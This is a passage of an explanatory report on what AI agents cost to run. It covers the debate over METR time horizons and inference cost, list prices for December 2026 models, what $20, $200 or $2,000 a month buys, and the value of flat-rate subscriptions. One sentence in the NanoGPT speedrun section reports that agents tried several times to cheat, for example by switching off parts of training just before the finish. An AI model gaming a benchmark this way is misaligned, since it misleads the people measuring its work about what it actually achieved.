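| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Tasks of about 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of two hours | $120 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human software engineer | Lowest rate | $120 |

At $350 an hour, a task at o3's full horizon would cost $525, and the model would fail it half the time. An engineer would do it for $180. Going by these figures, METR's reported time horizons partly reflect how much money it takes to reach them.

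Ord calls this moderate evidence and admits several weaknesses. The chart covers only a few models. Some agents hold back their answer until they have nearly used up the budget, which distorts the end of the curve. METR had no final prices for the OpenAI models when it made the chart, so it estimated them from the price of o1, an expensive model. Ord thinks the real costs could be several times lower. He did not plot hourly cost against release date or calculate trend lines. A later METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, shows the same link between horizon and cost, but the OpenAI models are closer to the rest.

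### The reply from METR's run data

A later reply to Ord reaches the opposite conclusion using records of individual runs that METR had published. Its author, whom the rest of this section calls the critic, works with the cost ratio:

**cost ratio = cost of the AI run ÷ cost of a person doing the same task**

For each model, the critic found the median cost ratio on tasks the model completed that were between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as its time horizon. The ratio was about 3% for current frontier models and had not risen as time horizons grew from minutes to hours. Longer tasks did not have higher cost ratios than shorter ones either. The bill grew because the agents were doing bigger jobs, each of which still cost a small share of what a person would charge.

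The critic also tested what happens when a user refuses to spend more than a set fraction of the human cost on any task. This takes two curves. One gives the chance that a model completes a task of a certain length, and the other gives the chance that a completed task came in under the spending cap:

**P(completed and affordable) = P(completed) × P(affordable, if completed)**

The affordable time horizon is the longest task for which this product is at least 50%. After 2024, it doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no cap and with caps from 1/4 down to 1/32 of the human cost. Tight caps ruled out some models and shortened the horizon somewhat, but they barely slowed its growth.

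The main criticism of Ord's method is that he divided the cost of long tasks by the length of shorter ones. The cost on METR's chart is the maximum an agent may spend on any one task. To reach its full horizon, an agent has to complete some tasks much longer than the horizon, so the cap must be high enough to cover those too. In the critic's example, dividing this cap by the horizon amounts to dividing the price of a four-hour task by 1.6 hours. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but on the chart it needs a cap of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. The critic estimates that, across models, this method overstates the typical hourly cost of successful tasks by a factor of 9 to 64.

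### Which reading holds up better

The critic is right about Ord's division. A cap is the most a user might have to pay, and most runs stop well short of it. Over many tasks, a user's bill depends on the typical cost, so the hourly rates of $120 and $350 are much too high as averages. They are closer to the amount a user must be ready to lose on a single hard task. When a run has cost $1.29 without finishing, the user can't tell whether it is about to fail or needs another $9.

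The 3% figure has the opposite problem, because it counts only successful runs. A model fails half its attempts at its 50% horizon. If a failed run cost as much as a successful one, each completed task would cost about 6% of the human price, and if failures cost five times as much, about 18%. When the critic included failed attempts, the ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spend heavily on failed attempts, but hardly changed for most other models. Even under the pessimistic assumption, agents are much cheaper than people.

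A subtler selection effect probably makes models' successes look cheap. Among tasks that take people the same time, models are likely to succeed more often at those that are cheap for them, for instance because they already know a fact that a person has to look up. The critic concedes this and relies more on the cost trend than on the cost level. That seems reasonable, because every model fails about half the tasks at its own horizon, so the selection should be about equally strong for old and new models and can't easily hide a rising trend. Cost ratios also stayed well below the human level at the 80% horizon, where models complete most tasks.

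The prices in the reply are also rough. The critic multiplied each run's tokens by the average of the model's input and output prices, although most of an agent's tokens are cached input. But the estimates came close to the exact cost in the few cases where METR had recorded it.

Ord discussed the issue with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, before the critic's analysis appeared. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt (2026) argues that bills can rise because models do larger tasks or because they use more computing relative to what a person would cost. Only the second brings AI closer to being too expensive to use. Greenblatt suspected that most of the progress in 2025 was of the first kind, though the curves in the post are made up for illustration.

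Ord pointed out in a reply to Greenblatt's post that the real curves often cross. For example, o1 did better than the newer o3 at small budgets. He added that the cheapest hourly rate can rise from one model to the next even when the newer model is better at every budget. Greenblatt answered that METR's curves record what an agent had achieved when METR cut it off early, and that an agent told its budget was small would probably do better. Ord accepted this point, which further weakens his evidence because the cheap end of each curve then understates what a user on a small budget could get.

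Other evidence fits Greenblatt's account. In a July 2026 survey of ways to measure agents, METR (2026) notes that new models seem to make the most difference at high spending, where they reach scores that older models could hardly have reached at any price. It cites work by McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer models improved mainly by doing more tasks, and doing them more reliably, rather than by using fewer tokens. Developers have used much of their progress to extend what agents can do, which is one reason the best agents stay expensive.

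Epoch AI makes a different objection to Ord. His analysis includes only models that were among the best when they came out, so it leaves out how much cheaper each ability becomes afterwards. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scoring about 27% took about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million in December. The price per token was higher in December, so the cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI warns that such falls may slow down, since very small models may never make good general agents, and models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle outside benchmarks.

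On balance, the critic has the better data and method, and the cost of an hour's worth of agent work probably did not rise much up to early 2026. The critic's records do not cover the premium models released since then, so they don't show whether a model at Fable 5's prices keeps the same ratio.

### METR's measurements in 2026

Time horizons have kept growing since that debate. According to METR's November 20 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), they now double about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. The report puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with answers that a program can check.

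Fast growth in METR's headline horizons does not show who is right about cost, because they are meant to capture the best a model can do at any price. Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026 that he would not be surprised if the horizons kept rising partly through higher spending on inference, and that he expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onwards.

The 27 hours also apply only to some kinds of work, and paying for a longer run doesn't necessarily produce good judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. It also reports that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

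In a separate study, METR (2026) compared agents with people at equal spending. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. It interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that each 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours of skilled work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

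METR then started agents from a record set in March 2026, when training took about 86 seconds. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains were random variation in training times. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports real gains of about 1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Opus 4.8, the two best models, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. By METR's estimate of human costs, paying a person $10,000 would have produced a gain of about 4%. The agents also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

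So agents were good value at first, then stopped finding many improvements. METR compares the work to picking apples, where an agent can reach only some of the fruit and a second run finds little more. This is somewhat encouraging for someone with $200, which is well inside the range where the better agents beat a person at the same price. But experiments on expensive rented chips made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and on the same split, $200 would leave only $20 to $60 for the agent's thinking. The human result is also small, since $200 of a person's labour would speed up training by less than 0.1%.

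These results are probably already out of date for the best models. The Decoder points out that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. The study also covers only agents working alone on a problem that people had already optimised heavily, which is a harder test than most hobbyists would set.

### What each reading means for someone with $200

The two readings give very different estimates of what $200 buys at the limit of an agent's ability. The table applies Ord's figure for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks and the critic's 3% ratio to a human rate of $120 an hour. Both figures come from older models, so applying them to a 27-hour task is an extrapolation.

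| | Ord's reading | The critic's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's cost per hour of human work | $120 | $3.60 |
| Human work that $200 covers | 1 hour 40 minutes | 56 hours |
| One attempt at a 27-hour task | $3,240 | $97 |

On Ord's reading, a hobbyist can afford only short jobs. GPT-5 did 45-minute tasks at about $13 an hour, so a $200 monthly budget would pay for about 20 of them. A 27-hour attempt would cost 16 times that budget, so long unsupervised runs would stay unaffordable until their price fell substantially.

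The critic's reading has more evidence behind it, and it implies that $200 a month already pays for two attempts at the longest tasks public models can manage. Each attempt has about an even chance of working, so the user can expect one success a month, or many more on shorter jobs. If failures cost several times more than the critic assumed, the user could expect less than one success on the longest tasks, but the budget would still cover plenty of shorter work.

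Even then, the budget is still a limit. If the cost ratio stays at 3% while horizons grow tenfold a year, an attempt at the longest possible task will cost ten times as much a year from now, or almost $1,000. That is beyond the hobbyist's $200 but within the enthusiast's $2,000. Today's 27-hour task should cost $10 to $20 by then, if the price of a given level of ability keeps falling five- to tenfold a year.

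## How long can an agent run on $20, $200 or $2,000 a month at metered prices?

How long a budget lasts depends on the price of tokens, how many the agent uses in an hour, and how much of that hour it spends waiting for other programs to finish. Prices are the easiest of these to establish, although most leading models changed price between September and December 2026.

### List prices in December 2026

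Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, costs $8 per million tokens of fresh input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cached input (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). All three prices are a fifth lower than those of Fable 5.1, released ten weeks earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2. Astra costs the same as Fable for fresh input and output (Willison, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, 2026), but twice as much for cached input, at $0.40. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much as Astra for every type of token (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026).

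Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, costs $4 for fresh input, $20 for output and $0.20 for cached input, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026).

On December 1, Google doubled the prices of its two flagship models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, to match Opus 5.5. The launch prices were always temporary, according to Faisal's *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (2026). Google gave notice of the Carbon increase on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Google Sets Gemini 4 Carbon API Rates at $4 and $20* (2026). The price of a given ability tends to fall, but the bill for someone who has settled on one model can still double overnight.

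Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has no single price because any host can offer it. *How much do tokens really cost?* (Wickham, 2026) compares 21 hosts, which charged from $0.21 to $3.45 for fresh input and from $9.33 to $17.25 for output. Six of them, including Moonshot, charged $3 for fresh input, $15 for output and $0.30 for cached input. Wickham, who develops data-science software, considers Kimi K3 slightly weaker than Opus 5.5 but uses it heavily because it is good value.

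The table adds GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's smallest model in that family, at the price OpenAI listed in September.

| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon or Argon | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Kimi K3, most common price | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 |
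| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Kimi K3, cheapest host overall | $0.28 | $0.13 | $9.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

### From three prices to one

A blended price averages the three prices according to how much of each type of token the agent uses. Wickham uses a mix that he describes as typical of agentic coding, with 20 input tokens for every output token and 95% of the input cached. Out of every 21 tokens, 19 are then cached input, one is fresh input and one is output:

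**blended price = (19 × cached input price + fresh input price + output price) ÷ 21**

For Fable 5.2 this is (19 × $0.20 + $8 + $40) ÷ 21, or about $2.47 per million tokens. The same calculation gives $1.32 for Opus 5.5 and the Gemini flagships. Kimi K3 costs $1.13 at the common price and $0.59 from the cheapest host.

The formula leaves out the charge for storing new text in the cache. Anthropic charges $10 instead of $8 for fresh input that it stores for five minutes, which would add about 4% to Fable's blended price.

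Hosts can rank very differently by blended price than by the price of fresh input. AkashML, one of the hosts Wickham lists, charges $1.20 for fresh input, well below the common $3. But it gives no discount on cached input, so its blended price is $1.81, the highest of the 21.

Some of the lowest prices may not last. Wickham suspects that a few of the cheapest hosts are spending investors' money to win customers, but he doubts that the common price is subsidized. He estimates that a business running Kimi K3 on its own eight-GPU server would pay about $23,000 a month, or $0.25 per million tokens if it kept the server busy three quarters of the time. Wickham calls this analysis crude, and it leaves out staff, but the gap between $0.25 and $1.13 leaves room for a fairly large error.

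### Running without a pause

To turn a blended price into hours, suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second without stopping. ModelIndex's *Gemini 4 Argon API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists a similar speed, 105 tokens a second, for Argon on Google's servers. At 100 tokens a second, the model writes 360,000 tokens an hour and, with Wickham's mix, reads another 7.2 million. On Fable 5.2, those roughly 7.6 million tokens cost $18.65.

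| Model | Blended price per million | Cost per hour | Hours on $20 | Hours on $200 | Hours on $2,000 | Cost of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $2.65 | $20.02 | 1 | 10 | 100 | $14,400 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $2.47 | $18.65 | 1 | 11 | 107 | $13,400 |
| Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 flagship | $1.32 | $10.01 | 2 | 20 | 200 | $7,200 |
| Kimi K3, common price | $1.13 | $8.53 | 2 | 23 | 234 | $6,100 |
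| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.66 | $5.00 | 4 | 40 | 400 | $3,600 |
| Kimi K3, cheapest host | $0.59 | $4.45 | 4 | 45 | 450 | $3,200 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.04 | $0.28 | 70 | 703 | whole month | $205 |

At this pace, Luna is the only model in the table that can run all month on $2,000, and $200 pays for less than half a day of the strongest models.

The hourly cost rises in proportion to speed, so a faster model uses up a budget sooner while doing the same work. Anthropic sells a Fast mode for Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as quickly at double the token price. At full speed, an hour would cost five times as much, about $93, and $200 would last a little over two hours. Google charges half price for its slower "flex" service, so $200 on Gemini 4 Carbon would last 40 hours instead of 20. Anthropic also halves the price of Fable 5.2 for batches of requests that it answers later, but batches suit agents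 badly because an agent usually needs each answer before it can take its next step.

### Waiting, and lighter work

Real agents do not write continuously, and they read far more than Wickham assumes. He gives no measurements to support his ratio of 20 input tokens to one output token. The bill shares that Yang and colleagues estimated from 8,058 coding sessions imply a ratio of nearly 300 to one, and the ratio in the 84-step coding session worked through earlier is about 180 to one.

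Reading more input for each token written lowers the average price per token but raises the cost of the work. In the 84-step session, Fable 5.2's blended price is only $0.58 per million tokens, less than a quarter of the figure above, because almost all the tokens are cached input. But the model now reads about nine times as much for each token it writes, so the total cost per million output tokens roughly doubles, from $52 to $106. A blended price is therefore meaningless without the mix of input and output tokens behind it.

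The heavier reading also changes which models are cheap.

| Model | Cost of the 84-step session | Sessions on $200 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $3.57 | 56 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $2.67 | 75 |
| Kimi K3, common price | $2.01 | 99 |
| Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 flagship | $1.78 | 112 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.89 | 224 |
| Kimi K3, cheapest host | $0.85 | 235 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.07 | 2,984 |

Astra costs a third more than Fable here because its cached input is more expensive; their other prices are identical. Kimi K3 at the common price costs more than Opus 5.5, a stronger model. An open-weight model saves money on long sessions only if the user finds one of the cheaper hosts.

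In the session, the model writes 25,200 tokens, which takes about four minutes at 100 tokens a second. The delay before each reply adds another three minutes in total, if every step has the 2.2-second delay that ModelIndex lists for Argon. Tools take up the rest of the time. Reading a file takes a moment, while a large set of software tests can take many minutes, and the model uses no tokens while it waits. The next table shows how much the average wait matters, assuming that the agent runs such sessions one after another and starts each with a fresh record.

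| Average wait for tools per step | Length of session | Fable 5.2, cost per hour | Fable 5.2, hours on $200 | GPT-6.2 Sol, hours on $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 minutes | $22.02 | 9 | 27 |
| 10 seconds | 21 minutes | $7.53 | 27 | 80 |
| 30 seconds | 49 minutes | $3.25 | 61 | 184 |
| 1 minute | 91 minutes | $1.76 | 114 | 341 |

With no waiting, the hourly cost is close to the $18.65 from Wickham's mix, even though the two calculations assume very different sessions. Waiting ten seconds per step cuts the hourly cost by two thirds. Most estimates of what an always-on agent costs therefore depend on the wait per step, which varies with the job and which few users will know in advance.

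Long waits can add to the bill. Anthropic's cheaper cache option stores text for five minutes, and *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, pairing new, record-high benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) lists a more expensive one-hour option at $16 per million tokens. If a test run takes six minutes, the five-minute cache expires and the user pays to store the agent's whole record again. For a record of 96,000 tokens on Fable 5.2, that costs $0.96 instead of $0.02. Five such waits near the end of the session would add about $4.70 to a bill of $2.67.

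Letting the record grow can also raise the price per token. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices for that model, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, that double for fresh and cached input and rise by half for output once a request passes 272,000 tokens. With Wickham's mix, those surcharges would make every hour 68% more expensive.

An agent can also stop working before its budget runs out. Willison quotes the software developer Theo Browne, who gave GPT-6.2 Astra the goal of making a new level for a video game. After two hours, it stopped to ask which of two video files a reviewer program should write to, a question Browne could not answer. A user who checked back the next morning would find most of the work still to be done, even though most of the budget was left.

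An agent that is idle most of the time costs much less than one that codes constantly, and it can run around the clock well within a hobbyist budget. In Faisal's example, a request with 20,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens costs $0.18 on the Gemini flagships. An agent that made one such request an hour, perhaps to check a mailbox, would cost $130 a month on those models, $259 on Fable 5.2, $65 on GPT-6.2 Sol and about $3 on Luna.

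With the cheapest models, an agent's tools can cost more than the text the model generates. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, so an agent that searches once a minute spends $0.60 an hour on searches, twice what it costs to have Luna generate text continuously. The smallest computer that OpenAI rents out for running an agent's code costs $0.09 an hour, or about $65 for a full month. Hobbyists can avoid the rental charge by running the agent's code on their own machines, but this is riskier.

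### Counting work instead of hours

Running time doesn't measure how much work an agent completes, so a budget can also be measured in the hours of human work it covers. Successful agent runs cost about 3% of what a person would charge for the same task, according to the finding discussed earlier. That is $3.60 per hour of human work for an engineer who charges $120 an hour, or $4.50 at $150 an hour, the rate METR used in its speedrun study.

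The 3% leaves out failed runs. The table shows how far the budgets go under different assumptions about what failures cost.

| Assumption | Cost per hour of human work | $20 buys | $200 buys | $2,000 buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost for failures | $3.60 | 5.6 hours | 56 hours | 556 hours |
| Half of runs fail, at the same cost as successes | $7.20 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 278 hours |
| Half of runs fail, at five times the cost | $21.60 | 0.9 hours | 9 hours | 93 hours |

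These figures are in hours of human work, while the price list, where $200 buys 11 hours of Fable 5.2, is in hours of running time. An hour of running Fable continuously costs $18.65, as much as 5.2 hours of human work at $3.60 an hour. Both estimates are right if the model does about five hours of an engineer's work in an hour of uninterrupted writing, which is plausible because it writes far faster than anyone can type.

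The running-time estimate assumes a particular token mix and speed, and it counts unproductive hours the same as productive ones. The work-done estimate needs neither assumption, but it relies on the ratio for models up to early 2026 still holding for the models on sale in December at their current prices. It also gives the same answer for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Sol, even though GPT-6.2 Sol's tokens cost about a quarter as much.

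Measured costs per task are a useful check because they include the cost of failed attempts. Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether an agent's change to a real open-source project is good enough for the project to accept. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at its High effort setting. Opus 5.5 cost $12.82 at its highest setting, for nearly the same score. Anthropic reports a score of 45.5% for Opus.

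If that score is roughly the share of tasks done acceptably, a good change costs about $15 on Fable and $28 on Opus. At $120 an hour, $15 pays for seven and a half minutes of an engineer's time, so the agent is cheaper for almost any change worth making. But with failures included, the agent costs as little as 3% of what the engineer does only if the change would take the engineer about four hours. For a one-hour change, it costs 12% as much.

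On $200, Fable could attempt about 30 such tasks. Someone who didn't check the results would accept around 16 bad ones.

The Opus result also shows that token prices are a poor predictor of what a job costs. Opus is half the price of Fable for fresh input and output, but it cost almost twice as much to reach the same score. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 have the same list prices apart from cached input. Yet on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, Astra scored 5.5 points higher at 5% of Fable's cost, according to OpenAI's figures in Newsroom America. The comparison is slightly uneven because Fable's results exclude nine tasks on which a fallback model stepped in.

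Much of the difference comes from the effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons. At its Max setting, Fable's cost on FrontierCode rose to $44.70 per task, while its score fell below the 49.1% it reached one setting lower, so each good change cost at least $91. When Willison asked GPT-6.2 Astra to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, the drawing cost 12 cents at High effort and 89 cents at Max. The Max drawing cost about 40% more than GPT-6 Astra's, which was 63 cents, even though the newer model's tokens were cheaper. A single drawing proves little, but a hobbyist who leaves the setting at Max can easily get only about a seventh as much work from a month's budget.

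Fable is worth its higher price mainly on work that Opus often gets wrong. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, Anthropic reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and 21.3% for Opus 5.5. Fable's blended price is also about 1.9 times as high, so if both models used the same number of tokens, each successful project would cost about the same. Fable would still be the better buy, because the user would have to find about 1.4 failures per success instead of 3.7.

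### What each budget sustains

All of these limits apply at metered prices. Flat-rate subscriptions can stretch them a long way.

With $20 a month, a user can run about seven 84-step coding sessions on Fable 5.2, or 22 on GPT-6.2 Sol, which is about five a week. Three attempts at a FrontierCode task on Fable would use up the budget, and one or two of them would probably succeed. A 27-hour task is out of reach, since a single attempt would cost about $97 at the 3% ratio. Only a very cheap model on light duty can run all month on $20. Luna, for example, could run every hour and leave most of the money unspent.

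A budget of $200 a month pays for two or three Fable sessions a day, or seven with Sol. It could instead cover two attempts at a 27-hour task, or keep Luna writing almost continuously all month, not counting search fees. It would not cover a single day of non-stop writing by Fable 5.2 (about $450) or Opus 5.5 (about $240), so the user has to choose between running a strong agent occasionally and a weaker one almost continuously.

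At $2,000 a month, a single agent can work around the clock on Fable 5.2 if tools take a minute per step, for about $1,270. Sol can do the same with waits of only ten seconds, for about $1,810. The budget also covers about 20 attempts at 27-hour tasks. An agent that hardly ever waits still costs $3,200 a month or more on every model in the price list except Luna.

These budgets run out much faster with large teams of agents. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 describes it coordinating hundreds of subagents (agents that it starts and directs), and sometimes more than a thousand. A hundred copies of Sol writing continuously would cost $500 an hour, so $2,000 would last four hours. A hundred copies of Luna would cost about $28 an hour, so $200 would last about seven hours and $2,000 almost three days.

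## How much further do flat-rate subscriptions stretch a small budget?

Private users mostly buy a subscription for $20 to $200 a month instead of paying by the token. It covers chat as well as coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Subscriptions are usually compared with metered prices by their API-equivalent value, which is what the tokens used under the plan would have cost at list price through the API, the interface that lets software send requests to a model and bills for each token. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, tested fully used $200 plans in 2026 and found them worth roughly 12 to 70 times what they cost. Even the low end, about $2,400 of tokens, is more than the $2,000 upper case buys at metered prices.

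### How a subscription meters use

The monthly fee in effect buys a number of credits, according to *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026), the report on SemiAnalysis's second test. Each model uses up credits at its own rates for fresh input, cached input and output. Subscribers see only meters that run from 0 to 100%, one over five hours, another over seven days, and sometimes a third for a top model such as Fable.

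The five-hour window matters most for unattended agents. An agent that starts at midnight and uses up its allowance by two o'clock does nothing more until five. Anthropic sells three plans to individuals and states their limits only as multiples of the cheapest plan's.

| Claude plan | Monthly price | Five-hour limit | Weekly limit | Fable models | Monthly API credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | 1x | 1x | Metered prices only | None |
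| Max | $100 | 5x | 5x | Up to half the weekly limit | $100 |
| Ultra | $200 | None for verified accounts | 10x | Up to half the weekly limit | $200 |

The Fable share is a cap within the weekly limit, not an addition to it, and Fable uses up the limit faster than other models do, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. OpenAI's plans have similar caps for particular models. Faster modes also have higher rates. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists 2.5 times the standard rate for Fast mode and 8 times for Ultrafast on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

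Credit rates don't follow list prices, so a plan has no single dollar value. For any given kind of work:

**API-equivalent value = credits in the plan × (list price of the work ÷ credits the work uses)**

Two jobs might each cost $1 at list price, one consisting mainly of output and the other mainly of cached input. If a plan charges ten credits for the first and five for the second, it is worth twice as much to someone who runs only the second kind of job as to someone who runs only the first. Long agent sessions are mostly cached input, so a plan's value for running agents depends largely on its credit rate for cached input.

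Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* explains that subscribers who reach a limit can pay for further requests at standard API rates, up to a monthly cap that they can also set to unlimited. A user who leaves this option off can lose no more than the subscription fee, however badly an agent behaves, but that protection disappears if they turn it on, remove the cap and set the balance to refill automatically.

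### What $200 bought in June and in October

In June 2026, SemiAnalysis bought one of each Anthropic and OpenAI plan, ran long coding tasks on each until the weekly limit ran out, and calculated what the tokens would have cost at pay-as-you-go rates (Tom's Guide, *'The math doesn't work'*). It estimated that a $200 plan provided at most about $8,000 worth of tokens a month on Claude and $14,000 on ChatGPT, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*. Many people had believed the maximum was about $2,000.

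Megalaa and colleagues used a different method in October. They repeatedly sent a model the same request, written so that nearly all the tokens were of one type, and recorded how far the provider's meter moved. Doing this for each plan, model and token type gave them the hidden credit rates, which they used to calculate what a plan is worth to someone running agents.

SemiAnalysis shares the detailed results only with paying readers, so the October dollar figures here come from a newsletter post about the test, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Subscription Value Gap* (Parekh, 2026).

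| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Long coding tasks until the weekly limit ran out | One token type at a time, read off the meter |
| $200 Claude plan | About $8,000 | $2,485 of Fable 5.1, which uses half the plan |
| $200 ChatGPT plan | About $14,000 | $2,897 of GPT-6 Astra |
| Value per dollar, Claude | 40 | 12, with half the plan left over |
| Value per dollar, ChatGPT | 70 | 14 |

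Anthropic's and OpenAI's subscriptions offered similar value on the companies' best models but very different value on the models they recommend for everyday work. Parekh reports that, on plans at the same price, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 offered about five times the API-equivalent value of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and that the gap remained when SemiAnalysis counted tokens instead of dollars.

The 84-step coding session from earlier costs $3.34 at Fable 5.1's list prices, so $200 pays for 60 such sessions at metered rates, while $2,485 covers about 740. If tools took 30 seconds per step, one agent would need 25 days of continuous work to finish the 740, and it would still have used only half the plan. The count is rough because the mix of tokens in that session may differ from the one SemiAnalysis assumed.

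### Why the two tests can't be compared directly

Subscriptions lost value over the four months, but the tests differ in too many ways to say how much of the apparent drop of two thirds or more is real.

Neither Fable 5.1 nor GPT-6 Astra was out in June, and plans are worth less on premium models. Parekh writes that the value per dollar of Anthropic's plans drops slightly from Sonnet 5.5 to Opus 5.5 and steeply for Fable 5.1. Wickham, also citing SemiAnalysis's October work, estimates that a $200 plan is worth $2,000 to $10,000. June's figure for Claude falls within that range.

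List prices also fell, which lowers the API-equivalent value even when the subscriber can do as much work as before. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-6.1 Sol, it kept its plans' token limits the same, so their dollar value dropped. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5, it raised the token limits for Opus by about 20% on Max and 50% on Pro, and the 84-step session became 47% cheaper. A Max subscriber could therefore run 20% more sessions on a plan whose dollar value had fallen by about 36%. Dollar values help compare a subscription with metered prices on a given day, but they are a poor measure of how much work it allows over time.

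In June, Anthropic was running a promotion that raised weekly limits in Claude Code by 50%. It was due to end on July 19, but Anthropic later extended it to August 31. SemiAnalysis probably ran its coding tasks in Claude Code, in which case the $8,000 would have been about $5,300 without the promotion.

October's figures went out of date almost as quickly. They apparently describe OpenAI's $200 plan just after the company halved its usage allowance, a cut it reversed at the end of the month. With the allowance restored, the plan would include about $5,800 worth of GPT-6 Astra usage at October prices, and Anthropic's fivefold lead on everyday models would shrink to about two and a half times.

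### Why providers sell below list price

A provider can afford to offer a plan worth many times its price if few subscribers use it fully. When Anthropic introduced weekly limits in July 2025, it expected them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. It said in the same statement (quoted in Willison, 2025) that some people ran Claude Code around the clock, and that one user on a $200 plan had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of usage.

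SemiAnalysis's June results include the share of the maximum that an average subscriber can use before the provider loses money. For the $200 plans it was 10% at Anthropic and 5.7% at OpenAI. These rates also reveal what SemiAnalysis assumed about costs, because:

**break-even share = plan price ÷ (maximum API-equivalent value × serving cost as a fraction of list price)**

If a $200 plan holds $8,000 of tokens at list price and breaks even at 10% use, or $14,000 and 5.7%, the serving cost is a quarter of list price. On that assumption, a subscriber who used up the Fable share of a Claude plan in October paid $200 a month and cost Anthropic about $620. The break-even shares for the $20 plans, 20% at Anthropic and 11.4% at OpenAI, imply that those plans held about $400 and $700 of tokens in June. At the bottom of the hobbyist range, a subscriber could therefore get 20 to 35 times the plan's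 price in tokens, half the multiple on the $200 plans.

Providers accept the losses partly to win customers. Megalaa and colleagues credit OpenAI's habit of resetting everyone's limits for some of the recent growth in Codex use, and say it forced Anthropic to withdraw planned cuts several times.

Flat-rate subscriptions may not last, because agents use far more compute than people typing questions do. Megalaa and colleagues estimate that subscriptions bring in 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take over 40% of its inference compute. Compute used by subscribers would then earn about a sixth as much as compute used by everyone else. Anthropic has already moved large companies to metered pricing. In May 2026, according to Forrester's *Anthropic's Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*, it replaced their fixed-fee seats of $40 and $200 a month with seats at $10 and $20 plus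 metered use, and ended their token discounts. Large firms now pay list price for tokens that hobbyists get for a small fraction of that.

According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis expected that providers could soon serve models at the level of Opus 4.8 profitably for $20 a month, while reserving the most advanced models for metered customers. Hobbyists would then get last year's capabilities at a flat rate that providers don't have to subsidize.

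### Cuts and reversals in 2026

Providers tried to cut back repeatedly during 2026, and users or competitors often made them think again.

In April, Anthropic briefly removed Claude Code from the $20 plan for new customers, then restored it after complaints. But its head of growth signalled that the plans no longer matched how people used Claude, The Decoder reported.

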